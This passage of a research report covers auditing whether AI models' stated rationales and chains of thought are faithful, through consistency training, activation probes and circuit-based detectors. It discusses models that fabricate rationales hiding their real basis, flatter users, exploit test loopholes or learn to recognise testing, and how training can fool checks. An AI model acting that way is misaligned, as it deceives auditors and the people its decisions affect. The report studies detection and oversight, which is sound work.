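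The bounds therefore matter most to an auditor with stored outputs, or to a group of customers who pool their refusal letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that such groups can't verify explanations of complex data and that a third party needs more access to the model. They are more optimistic about tables with few features, which may include many loan applications. Even there, they consider a low explainability loss necessary but not sufficient for trust. An individual customer can verify even less. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that a single explanation from a remote service can't rule out that the provider is hiding the real reason.

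### Models trained to pass

Training can make fabricated outputs harder to distinguish from faithful ones. *Position*, published in August 2026, proposes that developers train models directly for self-consistency. They would give the model related questions and score its answers together with a function φ, which is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. The model would then learn to maximise

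usual training objective + w × average φ

where the weight w sets the importance of consistency.

To score a chain of thought, the developer changes the facts that the chain presents as decisive and asks the question again. The score is 0 if the chain explains how the answer responds to the change, and −1 otherwise. An auditor would use essentially the same changed-input check.

The argument for the proposal is that ordinary training scores each response separately, but some faults appear only when responses are compared. For example, a model that flatters users may agree with two people who hold opposite opinions, and each answer may look reasonable on its own. Scoring consistency often requires no domain labels, and judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing a good answer. The proposal's developers think a model that could explain its own behaviour consistently would be easier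 to audit, even if it lost some accuracy. They also expect deception to become harder to sustain with more consistency requirements.

They acknowledge that consistent explanations can still be dishonest. A model could score well by giving overly cautious answers that never contradict each other, so they would combine the score with training for helpful, specific answers. They also warn that strong pressure for consistency might lead a model to develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it anticipate when someone is testing it.

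Suppose a developer applies this training to a lender's model that decides by postcode but cites debts. The model might learn to mention the postcode, or to base its decisions on debts. Either change would make its rationales more faithful. But it might instead learn to respond to debts only when they change in the ways used in training, and still rely on postcode elsewhere. All three outcomes improve the score, so the developer can't tell from the score which one occurred.

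Training that raises the pass rate of fabricated rationales can make a check much less useful to an auditor. Suppose 20% of rationales are fabricated, and a check passes 95% of faithful rationales and 40% of fabricated ones. About 10% of the rationales that pass are then fabricated. If training raises the pass rate for fabricated rationales to 90% without making any rationale more faithful, that share rises to 19%. This is almost the same as the 20% among all rationales, so the auditor learns almost nothing from a pass. Failures also become less informative, because the share of failures that are fabricated falls from 75% to 33%.

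Nobody has measured how often training produces this result. But Hase and Potts needed separate training for hints and for ordinary changes, so success on one check may not carry over to another. An auditor should therefore find out which checks the developer used in training and use different ones.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, show that consistency training can strengthen a fault that is itself consistent. They trained models to have known faults and then applied seven consistency methods. One group of models had learned to confirm users' wrong answers, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). Only 25% of 174 training runs reduced this fault, whereas 63% of 175 runs reduced the exploitation of loopholes in tests.

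Africa and Mani suggest that flattery survives consistency training because it follows a stable pattern of agreement and praise, while models exploit loopholes in many different ways. A rationale that always cites debts is also stable, so training for agreement between repeated answers might reinforce it. This is only an analogy, because they tested behaviour, not rationales. Consistency training also barely increased flattery in models that had already received instruction tuning. In Llama models, it raised flattery by an average of 19.8 percentage points without that tuning and lowered it by 0.2 points with it.

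### Replies to the theorems

The total variation bound rules out detection completely only if fabricated outputs imitate faithful ones perfectly. Experiments can show how far models are from doing so, because D also limits a test's AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + D − D²/2

Any measured AUROC above 0.5 therefore implies a minimum value of D. On the chains that experts labelled, the prompted judge's AUROC of 0.782 implies a D of at least 0.34, but the expert labels miss fabrications that leave no trace in the text.

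The hint experiment by Angdembay and colleagues avoids this problem because its labels don't depend on anyone's reading. A classifier that saw only the text separated chains produced under a hint from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.611 for Llama and 0.751 for Qwen, so D was at least about 0.12 for Llama and 0.29 for Qwen. Some of this separation reflects the unequal difficulty of the two sets of problems. The models did not imitate genuine reasoning perfectly in this experiment, but the traces of fabrication in their text may be faint.

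The theorem in *SIFT* and the bounds on local explanations assume restricted access, but an auditor may be able to negotiate broader access. New kinds of intervention can distinguish models that responded identically to earlier interventions, and queries chosen by the auditor can cover a region that random cases would miss. With access to internal activations, the auditor can examine more than the model's responses.

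### What internal access adds

A complete record of a model's weights and activations contains the whole computation, so two models that reach the same answer in different ways will have different records. The remaining difficulty is interpreting those records.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, describe a detector called CIE-Scorer that compares the written reasoning with the computation. It works in four steps:

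1. In each sentence, select the words where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed.
2. Trace which internal features contributed to those words. Researchers call the resulting network of contributions a circuit.
3. Build one graph of the reasoning from the circuits and another from the model's internal representations of the written sentences.
4. Measure the distance between the graphs, and flag the chain if it exceeds a threshold.

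On reasoning chains from Llama 3.1 8B in FaithCoT-Bench, the detector was 69% to 78% accurate across the four subjects, while a prompted judge was 53% to 74% accurate. The detector also needed less memory to audit the model's internals than an earlier method that traced every word. That method ran out of memory on two of the four subjects, even on a processor with 80 GB.

The detectors did not always work as well on subjects they weren't trained on. A detector trained on biomedicine did about as well on logic as one trained on logic. But most detectors trained on algebra and tested on another subject, or the reverse, had less than half the F1 score of a detector trained on the test subject.

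A more serious obstacle for an auditor is that CIE-Scorer needs faithfulness labels to learn which distances are suspicious and to set the threshold. The same expert readers supplied those labels, so the detector may have learned to find only the internal signs of flaws that a reader can see.

Linear probes are simpler detectors that look for a pattern in the activations that separates faithful from unfaithful chains. This table gives the AUROCs of probes that Angdembay and colleagues trained separately on right and wrong answers.

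| Trained on | Tested on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Right answers | Right answers | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | 0.53 | 0.55 |

For wrong answers, only the Llama probe detected a clear signal, in a group where the edit-based measures had detected nothing. For right answers, only the Qwen result was statistically significant, because Llama's 0.76 failed the permutation test. No probe trained on one kind of answer did clearly better than chance on the other. The samples were small, so the two kinds of unfaithfulness may still have something in common, but an auditor can't assume that one probe will detect both.

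A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. When Angdembay and colleagues altered Llama's activations along the direction its probe had found, they got only weak evidence that the direction affected the model's behaviour. Probes trained on planted controls also mostly failed on the expert-labelled chains.

Mohammad and colleagues compared detectors on nearly 15,000 chains, including cases with planted cues. Their own detector, also called SIFT, tracks how activations change from step to step and layer to layer. They trained it to ignore differences that don't affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing. The table shows AUROCs for three of the detectors on familiar data and after a change of subject, model or language.

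| Detector | Familiar data | New subject | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to edited reasoning | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Probe of the final layer | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The detector that used only responses was the best on familiar data and the worst everywhere else. This is a good argument for access to model internals, although the advantage on new models was small. In a wider comparison of six open models, SIFT had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78 on the model it was trained on and 0.54 to 0.66 on the others. Training it on three or four models reduced this drop but did not eliminate it.

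SIFT was also stable partly because it gave no verdict on 51% of the chains. When Mohammad and colleagues compared it with a simpler group of detectors that gave verdicts on the same share of chains, they found no significant difference.

Retraining the same detector from a different random starting point can change its verdicts too. In Mohammad and colleagues' figures, this accounts for 27% to 30% of the instability in five of the six detectors, which is enough to affect an audit. They state that the share is more than 80%, but their figures support that for only the sixth detector. They advise training each detector three or four times, averaging the scores and treating its verdicts as provisional.
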